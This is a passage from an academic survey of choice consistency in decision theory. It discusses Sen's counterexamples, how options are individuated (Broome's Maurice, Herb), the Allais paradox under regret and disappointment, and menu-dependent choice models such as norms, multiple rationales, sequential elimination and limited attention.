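Ordinary decision theory can explain the diner's choices. Suppose he values a good steak at 10, fish at 5 and a bad steak at 0. If he maximizes expected utility, he orders steak only when he thinks the chance of a good one is above one half. The news about the frog's legs might raise his estimate from 0.3 to 0.8. If we describe each dish as a gamble, "steak, probably bad" and "steak, probably good" are different options, and a single ordering fits both his choices. This doesn't work for the guest, who has no uncertainty about the apple.

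Baccelli argues that cases where the menu gives the chooser information don't violate contraction consistency. Suppose the woman first hears the invitation that includes drugs, and later a second invitation for coffee alone. She will decline both, since she doesn't want the company of a man who takes drugs even when he has none with him. She will also decline both if she hears them together, or if she can take back her first answer. A choice function gives a choice for every menu in a set, and the menus have no order. Baccelli therefore thinks we should record what people choose once they have learned whatever they can from the menus.

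He admits that this has a drawback, because it assumes one real situation that the menus help to reveal. If we treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation, as experimenters often do, the woman's two answers stand. Some of the people who answered Osborne and Rubinstein's questions saw only cameras A and B, so they could not have learned anything from camera C.

### Whether Sen described the options badly

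A defender of the axioms can say that the last apple is a different option from one of two apples, and that Sen found a violation only because he called both "an apple". As we have seen, we can remove any violation by redescribing the options. The usual worry is that this also removes the theory's content, but it need not.

Baccelli's example is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If we identify slices by weight, he repeatedly violates contraction consistency as larger slices are added, but if we identify them by rank (such as "the second largest"), he always takes the same option.

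Ben's rule for coffee is to take the middle of three sizes and the smaller of two, so he always takes the second-largest cup. Suppose we describe the café's cups by rank. Every pair then consists of the largest and the second largest, so a consistent person must take the larger cup from every pair or the smaller cup from every pair. Someone who takes the larger cup from pairs cannot take the middle of three, and someone who takes the smaller cannot take the largest of three. Only 4 of the 24 possible choice functions are consistent under this description, compared with 6 when we describe cups by size.

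Ben is one of the four, but Ana is not. She takes the medium if there is one and otherwise the small, so she takes the larger cup from small and medium but the smaller from small and large. This means that Ana is consistent and Ben is not if we identify cups by size, and the reverse is true if we identify them by rank. Both descriptions rule out most choice functions, so we can't reject either as empty. To decide which of the two people is consistent, we have to know whether they care about the amount of coffee or about not looking greedy.

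Baccelli makes the same point by giving each of Sen's characters a twin who makes the same choices and starts with the same beliefs, but cares about different things. The polite guest is coherent when he leaves the last apple, but his twin, who wants an apple and doesn't care about manners, is incoherent when he leaves it.

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura were more conciliatory. After building a model in which social norms bar certain options, they wrote of "a peaceful coexistence" between rationalizability theory and Sen's criticism. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply that such models, including their own more general one, do not weaken Sen's criticism. A theorist can write the guest's norm into the model only if he knows that the guest cares about norms, and which ones. A theorist who doesn't know this will list only the fruit, record a violation of consistency, and call the guest irrational.

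Economists distinguish the rationality of a person's goals from the coherence of the person's choices given those goals, and claim to judge only coherence. But choices that are coherent for one set of goals can be incoherent for another. Economists therefore have to take a view of the goals, and they do so when they list the options. The same problem arises if the theory starts from preferences, since transitivity also applies only to a given list of options.

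Economists do seem to need a view of the goals, but they can learn some of what they need from more choices, as they did with the customer's ten lunches. If the guest always left the last apple, the last pear and the last slice of cake, but took one when there were others, we would have good evidence that he follows a rule about last items. Sen could answer that the same choices also fit the rule "never take the last item unless the host is wearing green", if no host wore green. We dismiss that rule partly because of what we know about manners, which we didn't learn by watching this guest.

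### What critics think Sen has not shown

Baccelli separates two claims in the 1993 paper. The negative claim is that for every formal condition of consistency, there are cases in which a rational person could break it. The positive claim is that such a condition binds a rational person only given assumptions about preference. He thinks a close look at the examples weakens the negative claim and strengthens the positive one.

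Against the negative claim, Baccelli tries to find something in each example that satisfies contraction consistency. For the cake it is rank, and for the woman it is the choice she makes once she is fully informed. Sen's hardest case for him is a man who fasts when he could eat well, but eats when the only food available would leave him half-hungry. A paper Sen published in 1997 gives a clearer example of the same kind. Under an authoritarian government, a man reads the official newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale, but reads nothing when it is not, because he doesn't want anyone to choose for him. Baccelli replies that both men care about which menu they have. Given a choice between a menu with plenty of food and one with little, the first man would choose plenty and then fast, and his choices among menus satisfy contraction consistency.

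Baccelli concludes that a coherent person's choices always respect contraction consistency, although we may not know in advance what the options are. This would be trivial if the options could be described in any way, but Baccelli requires the description to match how the person thinks of them. So we have to know how the person thinks of the options before we can apply the axiom, which is Sen's positive claim. Baccelli accepts this and goes further than Sen, arguing that people's preferences help to determine what their options are.

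Sen doubted that redescribing the options could help. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, quotes his remark that defining options by how the chooser sees them would be "quite hopeless" for comparing menus, especially when the definition changes with every menu. His objection holds for definitions that include the whole menu, but not for those that use a slice's size rank, because every menu with two or more slices of cake has a second-largest one.

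Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, accepts that we must look beyond the choice function to a person's motives to tell whether the person is inconsistent. He denies that this conflicts with revealed preference or standard utility theory, and holds that we need the standard theory to explain actions by people's intentions. Whether he disagrees with Sen depends on what we mean by revealed preference. Little wanted to refer only to behaviour, and Dowding's concession defeats that programme. Someone who uses the axioms to test a stated view of what shoppers care about can accept everything Sen says about the guest and the diner.

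### Rules that choosers impose on themselves

Even if we know that the guest takes nothing out of politeness, we can still wrongly infer that he is better off without the apple. Jullien reports Sen's complaint that economists who infer what is good for a person from what she chose are trying to get "an empirical rabbit out of a definitional hat". If utility is only a record of choices, the claim that people maximize it implies nothing about their welfare or selfishness.

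Sen gave a fuller account in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). He distinguished a culmination outcome, which is what a person ends up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the person came to have it. Jullien illustrates this with Mike, who won't take the last apple from the plate but accepts it when the host hands it to him. When a drunken guest hands it to him and shouts "to hell with good manners", Mike declines in embarrassment. In all three situations he can end up with an apple or with nothing, but he doesn't always choose the same one, so his choices of culmination outcomes don't even form a choice function. His comprehensive outcomes differ, because taking an apple and accepting one are different acts.

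One of the reasons for such behaviour that Sen analysed is a constraint that people place on themselves. Write K(S) for the options on menu S that the guest allows himself to take. He ranks the apple first, a second apple next and nothing last, and this ranking never changes. His rule about last apples gives

K({apple, nothing}) = {nothing}

K({apple, second apple, nothing}) = {apple, second apple, nothing}.

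If he takes the option he ranks highest among those he allows himself, he takes nothing from the first menu and the apple from the second. He then violates contraction consistency even though he maximizes a fixed ordering, because he maximizes over only part of the menu.

We could instead say that he has no rule and that his ranking changes with the menu, so that he prefers taking nothing to taking the apple when there is only one. Both accounts fit his choices from the two menus, but they differ about what he wants. The host can test them by offering him the last apple. If he wants it and is holding back out of politeness, we should expect him to accept, as Mike does. If he doesn't want it, we should expect him to refuse.

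Constraints can also make the theory empty. If we may attribute any rule to a person, we can say that on every menu he allows himself only the thing he takes, and that rule fits all 24 of the café's choice functions. "Never take the last one" is different because it also applies to pears and cake, so taking the last pear would show that the guest doesn't follow it.

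## Which differences between options may count

A way of describing options has content only if it has limits. An individuation rule sets those limits by stating which differences make two options distinct. Philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about which rule to adopt. Most of them want to know what a rational person's preferences must be like, while an economist testing demand theory wants to know what people do, so a rule that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

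### Maurice stays at home

The best-known example comes from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. He considers it cultured, not cowardly, to choose Rome over the mountains. His preferences run in a circle, so no ordering of the three options fits them, yet he has a sensible reason for each.

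Splitting "home" into two options removes the circle. With ">" for "ranks above", Maurice's preferences become

home beside Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home beside mountaineering.

The split also means that the theory no longer rules out any pattern of these three choices. Before the split, as with the café's three cups, two of the eight possible patterns of choice from pairs were cycles, which fit no ordering. After the split, the same three choices link four options in a line, so they can't form a cycle, and all eight patterns fit an ordering.

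Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return on his shares. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. His preferences therefore form a cycle. Splitting Fiat into "Fiat beside Renault" and "Fiat beside Volkswagen" makes him as consistent as Maurice. Most people would want a rule that allows Maurice's split but not Herb's.

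### Broome's rule

Under Broome's rule, two outcomes are distinct exactly when some difference between them "makes it rational to have a preference". He calls such a difference a justifier. In the examples of Maurice and Herb, the outcomes are the options. Maurice has a justifier if it really is cowardly to stay at home when one could go mountaineering. Herb has none, because a Fiat share pays the same whatever else the broker has to sell.

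Broome also gives a version that lets people split options as they like but requires them to be indifferent between the resulting options unless a justifier separates them. Herb may then distinguish the two Fiats, but he has to rank them equally. He still ranks Volkswagen above one Fiat and the other Fiat above Renault, so his preferences are circular again.

Broome was attacking moderate Humeanism, the view that no single preference is irrational and that reason forbids only preferences that conflict with one another. It is named after David Hume, who held that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argued that the view is unstable. If Humeans accept every split, transitivity forbids nothing that anyone might choose. If they adopt Broome's rule, they have to say that Herb's preference for one Fiat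 over the other is irrational in itself. He concluded that a Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, answers that deciding which differences between options count is a job for another theory. Decision theorists assume that their initial description contains everything that matters to the chooser. Maurice may describe three options or four, but he can't claim that both lists are complete. He is inconsistent if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. A separate "theory of representation" would have to determine which list is right. Mamou wants to keep the two theories apart because, if a single theory both chose the description and judged the choices, we could never tell a bad description from bad reasoning.

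Mamou's example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. People usually prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain result is described as "400 people will die", they usually prefer the gamble. Theorists call this inconsistent, which requires assuming that 200 saved and 400 dead are the same outcome. The assumption seems safe here because it is hard to think of a reason to care about the difference.

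The division of labour protects the Humean's decision theory but, as Filipović objects, it moves Broome's question to the theory of representation without answering it. If that theory includes whatever matters to the chooser, Herb has his four options. If it leaves out something that matters to Herb, it implies that he ought not to care about it, which the Humean was trying to avoid saying.

### Does consistency then depend on a theory of what to care about?

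Under Broome's rule, a difference between options counts only if it makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin point out that "makes it rational" can mean two things. On a thin reading, a preference is rational if it fits the person's other desires and beliefs, whatever those are. On a thick reading, which Broome seems to have meant, those desires and beliefs must be justified too. A guest who takes the smaller slice of cake out of politeness passes the thin test at once. To apply the thick test, we have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that party, and perhaps what justifies politeness as an institution.

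The thick reading gives verdicts only to someone who already has views on which differences matter, and those views soon fail to settle cases. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would spend a day at home watching a documentary about mountains. He prefers mountaineering to home because he would feel silly turning down real mountains to look at them on television. If feeling silly justifies splitting "home" into two options, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of Fiat when it is offered beside Volkswagen does not justify splitting "Fiat", since both are unpleasant feelings that arise from the rejected alternative. We seem to need a list of feelings that a rational person may have. Broome's test for a justifier is whether it makes the outcome better or worse, but to decide whether feeling silly makes a day at home worse, we must already have a view on whether Maurice is right to mind it.

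The thin reading avoids this but faces an objection from the philosopher James Dreier. We can almost always invent a concern that would make someone's choices coherent, but the person may not have that concern. If the guest took the smaller slice absent-mindedly, politeness would make the choice coherent but would not be the reason for it.

### Preferences that nobody can act on

A Humean could say that transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences after splitting, because it applies to the four new options. Maurice ranks home beside Rome above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank home beside Rome above mountaineering.

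Broome replies that nobody could ever face that choice, because if mountaineering is the alternative to staying at home, Rome isn't. Maurice's four options form six pairs, only three of which can come up as choices. Every pattern of choice in those three fits some ordering, so a violation of transitivity always involves a pair that nobody could offer him. The Humean must therefore allow any pattern of what Broome calls practical preferences.

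Dreier accepted that such preferences are "non-practical" but thought they could still distinguish consistent people from inconsistent ones. Maurice can imagine staying at home without being a coward and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. His preferences are transitive if he would, but not if he would still rather climb, or if he had never noticed the circle and has no view about cowardice. There is a precedent in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which assumes that people can rank acts that lead to the same result whatever happens, though hardly any real act does.

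Whether we can test a split depends on how we describe it. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between "home beside Rome" and mountaineering, but someone could offer him "home, without being a coward" as an alternative to mountaineering. Suppose he climbed a frightening peak last month, so that neither he nor anyone else would think him a coward for resting this weekend. If he can now choose between home and mountaineering, the theory predicts that he will stay at home. If he goes mountaineering, cowardice was not the explanation. Herb's split allows no such test, because his two Fiats differ only in the name of the other share.

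### The chooser's own concerns

Dreier's idea suggests a rule that doesn't refer to what it is rational to care about. The philosopher Lara Buchak formulates it this way: two outcomes are different if and only if the person has a preference between them. Philip Pettit proposed in 1991 that people want options for the sake of their properties. If John wants to go to the cinema but going would disappoint his mother, the outing has one property he wants and one he doesn't. Buchak draws a second rule from Pettit, on which outcomes differ if and only if they differ in properties that the person desires or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule, because anyone trying to find out a person's actual preferences would start by guessing which properties the person cares about. Pettit concluded that decision theory has to rely on our everyday understanding of people's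 motives.

The borrowing seems unavoidable if we have only the three choices. Mamou describes Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves Rome. But she chooses home over Rome because she is sensitive about an old rivalry between Italy and her own country, and going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She fails Dreier's test when asked about home and the mountains, since she would rather ski than stay at home. Mamou infers that the test condemns people whose preferences make sense.

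Dreier could answer that it was the wrong question for Mauricette. She splits Rome, so we should ask whether she would prefer Rome to home if Rome didn't make her homesick, and she presumably would. To pick the right question, however, we have to know which option to split, and we can't learn this from her three choices, because splitting any one of the options breaks the circle. Mamou adds that checking every such comparison puts a heavy burden on the chooser.

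Further choices would help tell Maurice and Mauricette apart. If each could choose between Paris and home, Maurice, who finds cities boring, should stay home, while Mauricette, who has nothing against France, may well go. The rule therefore needs evidence beyond the choices it is meant to make consistent, but some of that evidence can be other choices. Asking is quicker. Baccelli and Mongin note that the answer has to establish both that the person draws the same distinction as the theorist and that she ranks the two sides as he supposes. The second condition matters because a guest may know which slice is the polite one and not care.

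Herb is a harder case for this rule. Filipović argues that the rule counts him as consistent, because he really does feel differently about the two Fiats. Filipović thinks the underlying problem is that the same interests decide both what counts as an option and how the options rank, so the two will rarely conflict. This is somewhat too quick, because Herb also says that he wants only a high return, and by that standard the two Fiats are the same. Whether he is consistent depends on whether we go by his aim or his feelings, and "the chooser's own concerns" doesn't specify which.

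Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's rule to Broome's, but they let the theorist fall back on Broome's when evidence is hard to get. The theorist then infers that a person has a concern because having it would make sense of their choices. This may be reasonable when interpreting a friend, but an economist can't use it to test whether people are consistent, because it assumes that they are.

### Counting only what people receive

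Filipović proposes to identify options by what a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. A day at home then counts as the same option whatever Maurice turned down. The rule still allows some non-physical differences, since a stolen $100 differs from a gift of $100 whatever else was available.

Every pair of options can now come up, so transitivity has its full content. Maurice violates it, and Filipović concludes that rationality does not require transitivity in every domain. The violation is less of a problem for an economist who claims only that people's choices among destinations fit an ordering. Maurice's choices are a counterexample to that claim, and the critics were asking for a theory that can have counterexamples.

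The rule also bears on the most popular argument for transitivity, the money pump. Maurice is due to go mountaineering. A trader charges him a little to swap that for a trip to Rome, then a little more to swap Rome for staying home. When the trader offers him mountaineering again, staying home would be cowardly, so he pays to go and ends up where he started with less money. Broome thought this unfair because the trader has changed what Maurice had, "as though you stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović replies that the trader used no trick or special knowledge, and that if transitivity among finely distinguished options doesn't protect Maurice from such losses, the money pump is no argument for transitivity.

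Filipović seems right about the argument, though Maurice need not lose the money. If he foresees the last offer, he can refuse to pay for the earlier swaps. Filipović also cites a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig (2016) of more than 100 studies in which people violated axioms of rationality. The review found no evidence that anyone had been money-pumped.

Which differences count can also depend on the purpose of the model. A travel agent who wants to forecast bookings has reason to count home, Rome and the mountains as three options and to treat cowardice as part of the explanation. A friend advising Maurice has reason to count four. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz allows that for some applications it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule for combining utilities. He regrets that people use the name "decision theory" both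 for this project and for the study of what it is rational to do given everything a person cares about. Choosing the options to suit a purpose keeps a model testable, provided the modeller states the purpose before seeing the choices, but it can't settle whether Maurice is rational.

### The Allais choices under each rule

The Allais choices are the most useful case for comparing the four rules, because the rules give different results on them. The table restates the choices using an urn of 100 numbered balls. Each gamble's payoff, in millions of francs, depends on which ball is drawn. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

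| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Savage's sure-thing principle rules out the common pattern of preferring A to B and D to C. Under the principle, a preference between two gambles should not depend on the balls for which they pay the same. A pays the same as B on balls 12–100, and C pays the same as D. On balls 1–11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

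The appeal to regret concerns ball 11, which pays nothing under both B and D. Someone who draws it after choosing B has passed up a certain 100 million, while someone who draws it after choosing D was likely to win nothing whichever option she chose. If "nothing, after passing up a sure 100 million" is a different outcome from "nothing", then B and D no longer match on ball 11, and the principle doesn't apply.

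If only money counts, getting nothing is the same outcome whichever gamble it comes from, and people who take A and D violate the principle. If the chooser's concerns count, the answer depends on whether getting nothing bothers her more in one gamble than in the other. Baccelli and Mongin think it would be fruitless to ask her outright, since the table is the theorist's construction. She might say that she avoided B for fear of regret, but regret could affect her preferences in several ways, some of which don't involve treating the two cases of getting nothing as different outcomes.

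Under Broome's rule, regret counts as a difference between outcomes only if it is rational to care about it. Regret is unpleasant, which is a reason to care. But someone who took B because it was the better gamble has nothing to reproach herself with when it loses, so one may think her regret is misplaced. Two people who agree on every fact about the choices could therefore disagree about whether those choices violate expected utility theory, because they disagree about whether it is rational to care about regret. A modeller pricing lottery tickets may need to count only differences in money.

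After considering this appeal to regret, Tversky warned in 1975 that unlimited reinterpretation would leave the theory empty "from both descriptive and normative standpoints". It would be normatively empty because it would give no advice to someone who has taken A and can't decide between C and D. It would permit either choice, as long as she described ball 11 to suit. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson wrote in 1979 that one of Savage's postulates "would be tautological" if theorists redefined the consequences after every apparent violation, and asked for "some balance".

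Baccelli and Mongin propose a different check. They put the feeling that the redescription mentions into a worked-out theory and see whether the theory yields the choices. Suppose a person picks the gamble with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is the utility she missed by not choosing the other gamble. With invented utilities of 0 for nothing, 10 for 100 million and 15 for 500 million, A risks a regret of 5 (on balls 1–10) and B a regret of 10 (on ball 11), so she takes A. But C also risks 5 and D also risks 10, so she takes C rather than D. The story about regret left out that C would have paid 100 million on ball 11, so a person who chose D has as much to regret as one who chose B. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory does yield A and D, but only by assuming that a separate draw settles each gamble, and it then violates the sure-thing principle.

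Disappointment explains the choices better. It compares what a gamble paid with its average payoff, which is 139 million for B and 50 million for D. In David Bell's 1988 theory, winning nothing hurts more when the average was higher, and Baccelli and Mongin confirm that such a theory can produce the choices of A and D. They count this as another failure, because a person who compares results across balls in this way violates the sure-thing principle for money. They conclude that neither feeling can both explain the choices and save the principle.

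That is fair to anyone who wanted to save the principle, but others have wanted something else from redescription. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, report that Richard Bradley's book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) largely endorses redefining outcomes in response to the Allais paradox. Schwarz would keep the rule that people average utilities and put the constraints on the utility function.

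A simplified version of disappointment shows what such a constraint can do. Suppose utility equals millions of francs, minus a fixed disappointment penalty, say 50, whenever the prize is below the gamble's average. Then A is worth 100, B is worth 139 − 0.9 × 50 = 94, C is worth 11 − 0.89 × 50 = −33.5, and D is worth 50 − 0.9 × 50 = 5, so the person takes A and D. For her to take A over B, her penalty must be above 43.3. An even chance of 150 million or nothing is then worth 75 minus half her penalty, which is less than 53.4, so she must prefer a certain 55 million. If she takes the even chance instead, this account of her choices is false.

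## Models that let the menu matter without allowing everything

The disappointment penalty made the value of a prize depend on what else the gamble could have paid, but the model could still fail a test because the size of the penalty was fixed. Economists have built similar models of choice from menus, in which the menu can affect what a person takes only in a stated way. For each model, we can ask how many of the café's 24 choice functions it allows and what it implies about Ben, who takes the smaller of two cups and the middle one of three.

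### Norms that forbid some options

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option the norm forbids people to take from it. For the guest who won't take the last apple, the list contains the pair "apple, from a menu with one apple". Options the norm doesn't forbid are admissible, and every menu must have at least one. A person's choices fit the model if they never take a forbidden option and some ordering ranks what they take at least as high as every admissible option on the menu.

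Forbidden options drop out of the comparison, so a guest who leaves the last apple doesn't reveal that he prefers nothing to an apple. Bossert and Suzumura therefore define revealed preference so that choosing x reveals x to be at least as good as y only if y was admissible on that menu. They prove that, for a given norm, a person's choices fit an ordering if and only if the options chosen from each menu include every admissible option that these comparisons show, directly or through a chain, to be at least as good as every admissible option there.

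Suppose that politeness forbids taking the largest cup on the menu. A person must then take the small when the café offers small and medium, or small and large, and the medium when it offers medium and large. Only the full menu leaves a choice, between small and medium. Two of the 24 choice functions fit this theory, while six fit the standard one, so this theory rules out more. Ben's choices match one of the two. We can infer that he prefers medium to small, although he takes the small when those are the only cups. We learn nothing about how he ranks the large, because the norm forbids it on every menu.

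That inference requires knowing the norm. If an economist may posit any norm after seeing the choices, the model is as empty as Sen's self-imposed rules were without limits, because the norm can forbid every option people didn't choose. Bossert and Suzumura put no limits on where norms come from, though they say they don't recommend arbitrary ones. Their theorems take the norm as given, so they don't justify inferring it from the choices.

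Appeals to culture face the same problem. *On Contextually Embedded Choices* (Lanzi, 2004) reports a theorem by the economist Donald Katzner that any inconsistent choice function can be made consistent by adding a finite set of cultural conditions to the descriptions of the options. Katzner concluded that "by selecting an appropriate context, all choice behaviour is explainable", which is essentially what critics mean when they call utility theory a tautology.

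An economist can avoid this by listing the possible norms in advance. Suppose the list is no norm, a norm against taking the largest cup, and a norm against taking the smallest. Then 8 of the 24 choice functions fit, namely the six that fit an ordering, Ben's, and the mirror image of Ben's, which picks the larger of two cups and the middle of three. It is also easier to find evidence of norms than of most preferences, since people teach norms to children and complain when others break them.

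### Never taking the largest piece

In 1996, Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner proposed a rule for people like the guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake. As Bossert and Suzumura describe it, the person ranks the options. If one option ranks above all the others, the person sets it aside and takes the best of the rest. If several tie for first, the person chooses from among those.

Bossert and Suzumura object that the formula selects all the tied slices, while Baigent and Gaertner's verbal version lets the guest take any one. This gap seems small to me. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, reads a set of chosen options as the options the theorist can't rule out, and on that reading the two versions agree.

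The theory that everyone takes their second favourite allows only one of the 24 choice functions, Ben's, if the ranking is fixed as large first, medium second and small last. If the ranking can be any of the six strict orderings, the theory allows six choice functions, none of which fits the standard theory that everyone takes their favourite. The standard theory also allows six, so the two theories rule out the same number. Ana's choices satisfy the standard theory and violate the second-favourite one.

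The rule is less convincing when people rank the options differently. Bossert and Suzumura imagine a basket with one apple and one orange. Under the rule, a guest who prefers apples would have to take the orange, but good manners don't require that, because everyone else may prefer oranges.

### Several orderings

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, let a person have several orderings. The model fits the person's choices if each choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one of the orderings. The diner who switches from fish to steak needs two orderings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

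Any choice function can be explained if we allow enough preference orderings, so Kalai and colleagues propose finding the smallest number that explains a person's choices. If one ordering is enough, the person is rational in the usual sense. The more orderings are needed, the less the explanation means.

Two orderings are always enough for three cups. There is always a cup, say the large, that the person did not take from the full menu. One ordering can then put small first and large second, and the other can put medium first and large second. When the person takes a small or a medium, the ordering with that cup at the top accounts for the choice. When they take a large, they are choosing from a pair, and the ordering headed by the missing cup ranks large above the other cup in the pair. Each of the 24 choice functions therefore fits some pair of orderings. The same argument shows that N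 − 1 orderings are enough for N options.

Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options N grows, the share of choice functions that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 orderings tends to zero. So with many options, finding that a few orderings explain someone's choices would be informative.

However, the number of orderings is a poor guide to how simple someone's motives are, because a rule that takes one sentence to state can require many orderings. A person who always takes the second-best option needs log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is 10 for a thousand options. A voter who always picks the median of an odd number of candidates needs more than N − 6√N, which is 40 when there are 100 possible candidates.

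The number of orderings needed to fit someone's choices can also be lower than the number of her motives. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who takes the most moral option if it is moral enough, and otherwise the one she enjoys most. She has two motives, but her choices fit a single ordering, which ranks the sufficiently moral options first, by how moral they are, and then the others by how much she enjoys them.

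Giarlotta and colleagues point out in another paper that the model doesn't require any link between an ordering and the menus it applies to. Kalai and colleagues accept that the explanation of the diner's choices is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ordering applies, and they call for more structured versions of the model.

In one such model for the café, one ordering applies when there are large cups and another when there are not. The choices from the three menus with a large cup must fit a single ordering, which allows five combinations. Either choice between small and medium is allowed when there is no large cup, so 2 × 5 = 10 choice functions fit the model. Ben's is among them, with medium above small above large when the café has large cups, and small above medium when it doesn't. If the economist may decide which cup causes the switch after seeing the choices, 18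 fit.

### Elimination in stages

*Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2004) describes people who apply several criteria in sequence. Each criterion removes every option it ranks below another remaining option, and it may leave many pairs unranked. A hiring panel, for example, might discard all candidates in certain fields and then choose by publications. The model has empirical content because the criteria and their order are the same for every menu.

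In another of their examples, an arbitrator must divide an asset between two people. He first discards any division that leaves both people worse off than another available one, and then takes the most equal of those left. With invented amounts, suppose that division A gives the two people 4 and 4, B gives them 12 and 5, and C gives them 3 and 8. Offered all three, he discards A because B is better for both people, and then takes C because it is more equal than B. Offered only A and C, he discards neither and takes A because it is more equal. He also takes C over B and B over A, so his choices from pairs form a cycle. No ordering of the divisions fits these choices, but he has applied the same two criteria throughout.

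Manzini and Mariotti prove that a person's choices fit two stages of elimination exactly when they satisfy two conditions.

- *Expansion*: an option that the person takes from each of two menus is also the one they take from the combined menu.
- *Weak WARP*, a weaker form of the weak axiom: if the person takes x over y when only those two are available, and also takes x from some larger menu containing y, they don't take y from any menu in between.

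With three cups, no menu lies between a pair and the full menu, so only the expansion condition matters. If one cup wins both of its pairs, the person must take it from the full menu. That excludes the twelve choice functions that resemble Ben's. If the pairs form a cycle, no cup wins both of its pairs, and any choice from the full menu is allowed. The model allows the six choice functions that fit an ordering and the six with cycles, 12 of the 24 possible. In the framework of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, treating a cup as a different option when the number of cups changes allows choices like Ben's and excludes cycles.

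Extra stages wouldn't accommodate Ben. He takes a small over a medium, so the first criterion that compares the two must favour the small. He could then take a medium from the full menu only if an earlier criterion eliminated the small in favour of the large. But that criterion would also eliminate the small when only those two cups are available, and Ben takes the small from that pair.

When choices do fit, we can infer something about the sequence of criteria. The arbitrator takes A over C but takes C from the full menu, so B must have eliminated A before he could compare A with C. We can't tell whether his preference for C over B belongs to the first stage or the second, because his choices would be the same either way.

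In the abstract of the published version, *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), Manzini and Mariotti offer their model as an explanation of the cycles that experimenters have observed. Cycles do seem common, if Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire about holiday packages is a guide, but Osborne and Rubinstein's questions about cameras are harder to reconcile with the model. Adding camera C raised B's share by 16 percentage points, so if the people answering the two questions were alike, at least 16% of them would choose A when only A and B are listed, but B when C is listed too. Under the model, all of those people would have to choose C over A, because otherwise A would win both of its pairs and they would choose it from the full list. That is hard to believe, since they choose A over B, and C is worse than B. The evidence is indirect, though, because the reported questions didn't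 offer C against A alone.

### Limited attention

Inferring preferences from choices usually involves assuming that people consider every option on the menu. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, cite well-established findings from marketing and psychology that shoppers don't consider all the brands in a market before buying. In their model, a person has one preference ordering and chooses the highest-ranked option she notices.

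If the model set no limits on what a person notices, it would fit any choice, because we could always say that she noticed only what she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore require that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) regard this as a fundamental property of inattention, since removing an option that someone overlooks shouldn't affect her choice.

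This restriction lets us learn about both attention and preference. When large cups run out, Ben switches from medium to small. He must therefore have noticed the large on the full menu, and since he took the medium, he ranks medium above large. We can't tell how he ranks small. He may like medium best but overlook it when the only other size is small, or he may like small best but overlook it when all three sizes are available. An economist who inferred from either choice alone which cup was best for him could therefore be wrong.

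With three cups, this model allows all 24 choice functions. Each one fits a person who ranks the cup they take from the full menu highest, notices every cup on that menu, and, when offered a pair, notices only the cup they take. The restriction holds because removing the overlooked cup from a pair leaves the cup they noticed.

The model starts to rule out choices when there are four options. Suppose the café also sells espresso, and a customer, Lena, chooses as follows.

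| Menu | Lena takes |
|---|---|
| small, medium, large | small |
| small, large | large |
| small, medium, espresso | medium |
| medium, espresso | espresso |

Taking the medium off the first menu changes her choice, so she noticed it there and ranks small above it. Taking the small off the third menu also changes her choice, so she noticed it there and ranks medium above it, but no ordering can rank each above the other. Giarlotta and colleagues find that limited attention allows 324 of the 864 patterns of choice from four options, and two-stage elimination allows 11, when patterns that differ only in the options' labels count as one. *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) explains the method, which was to work through the elimination models case by case and use a computer program for limited attention.

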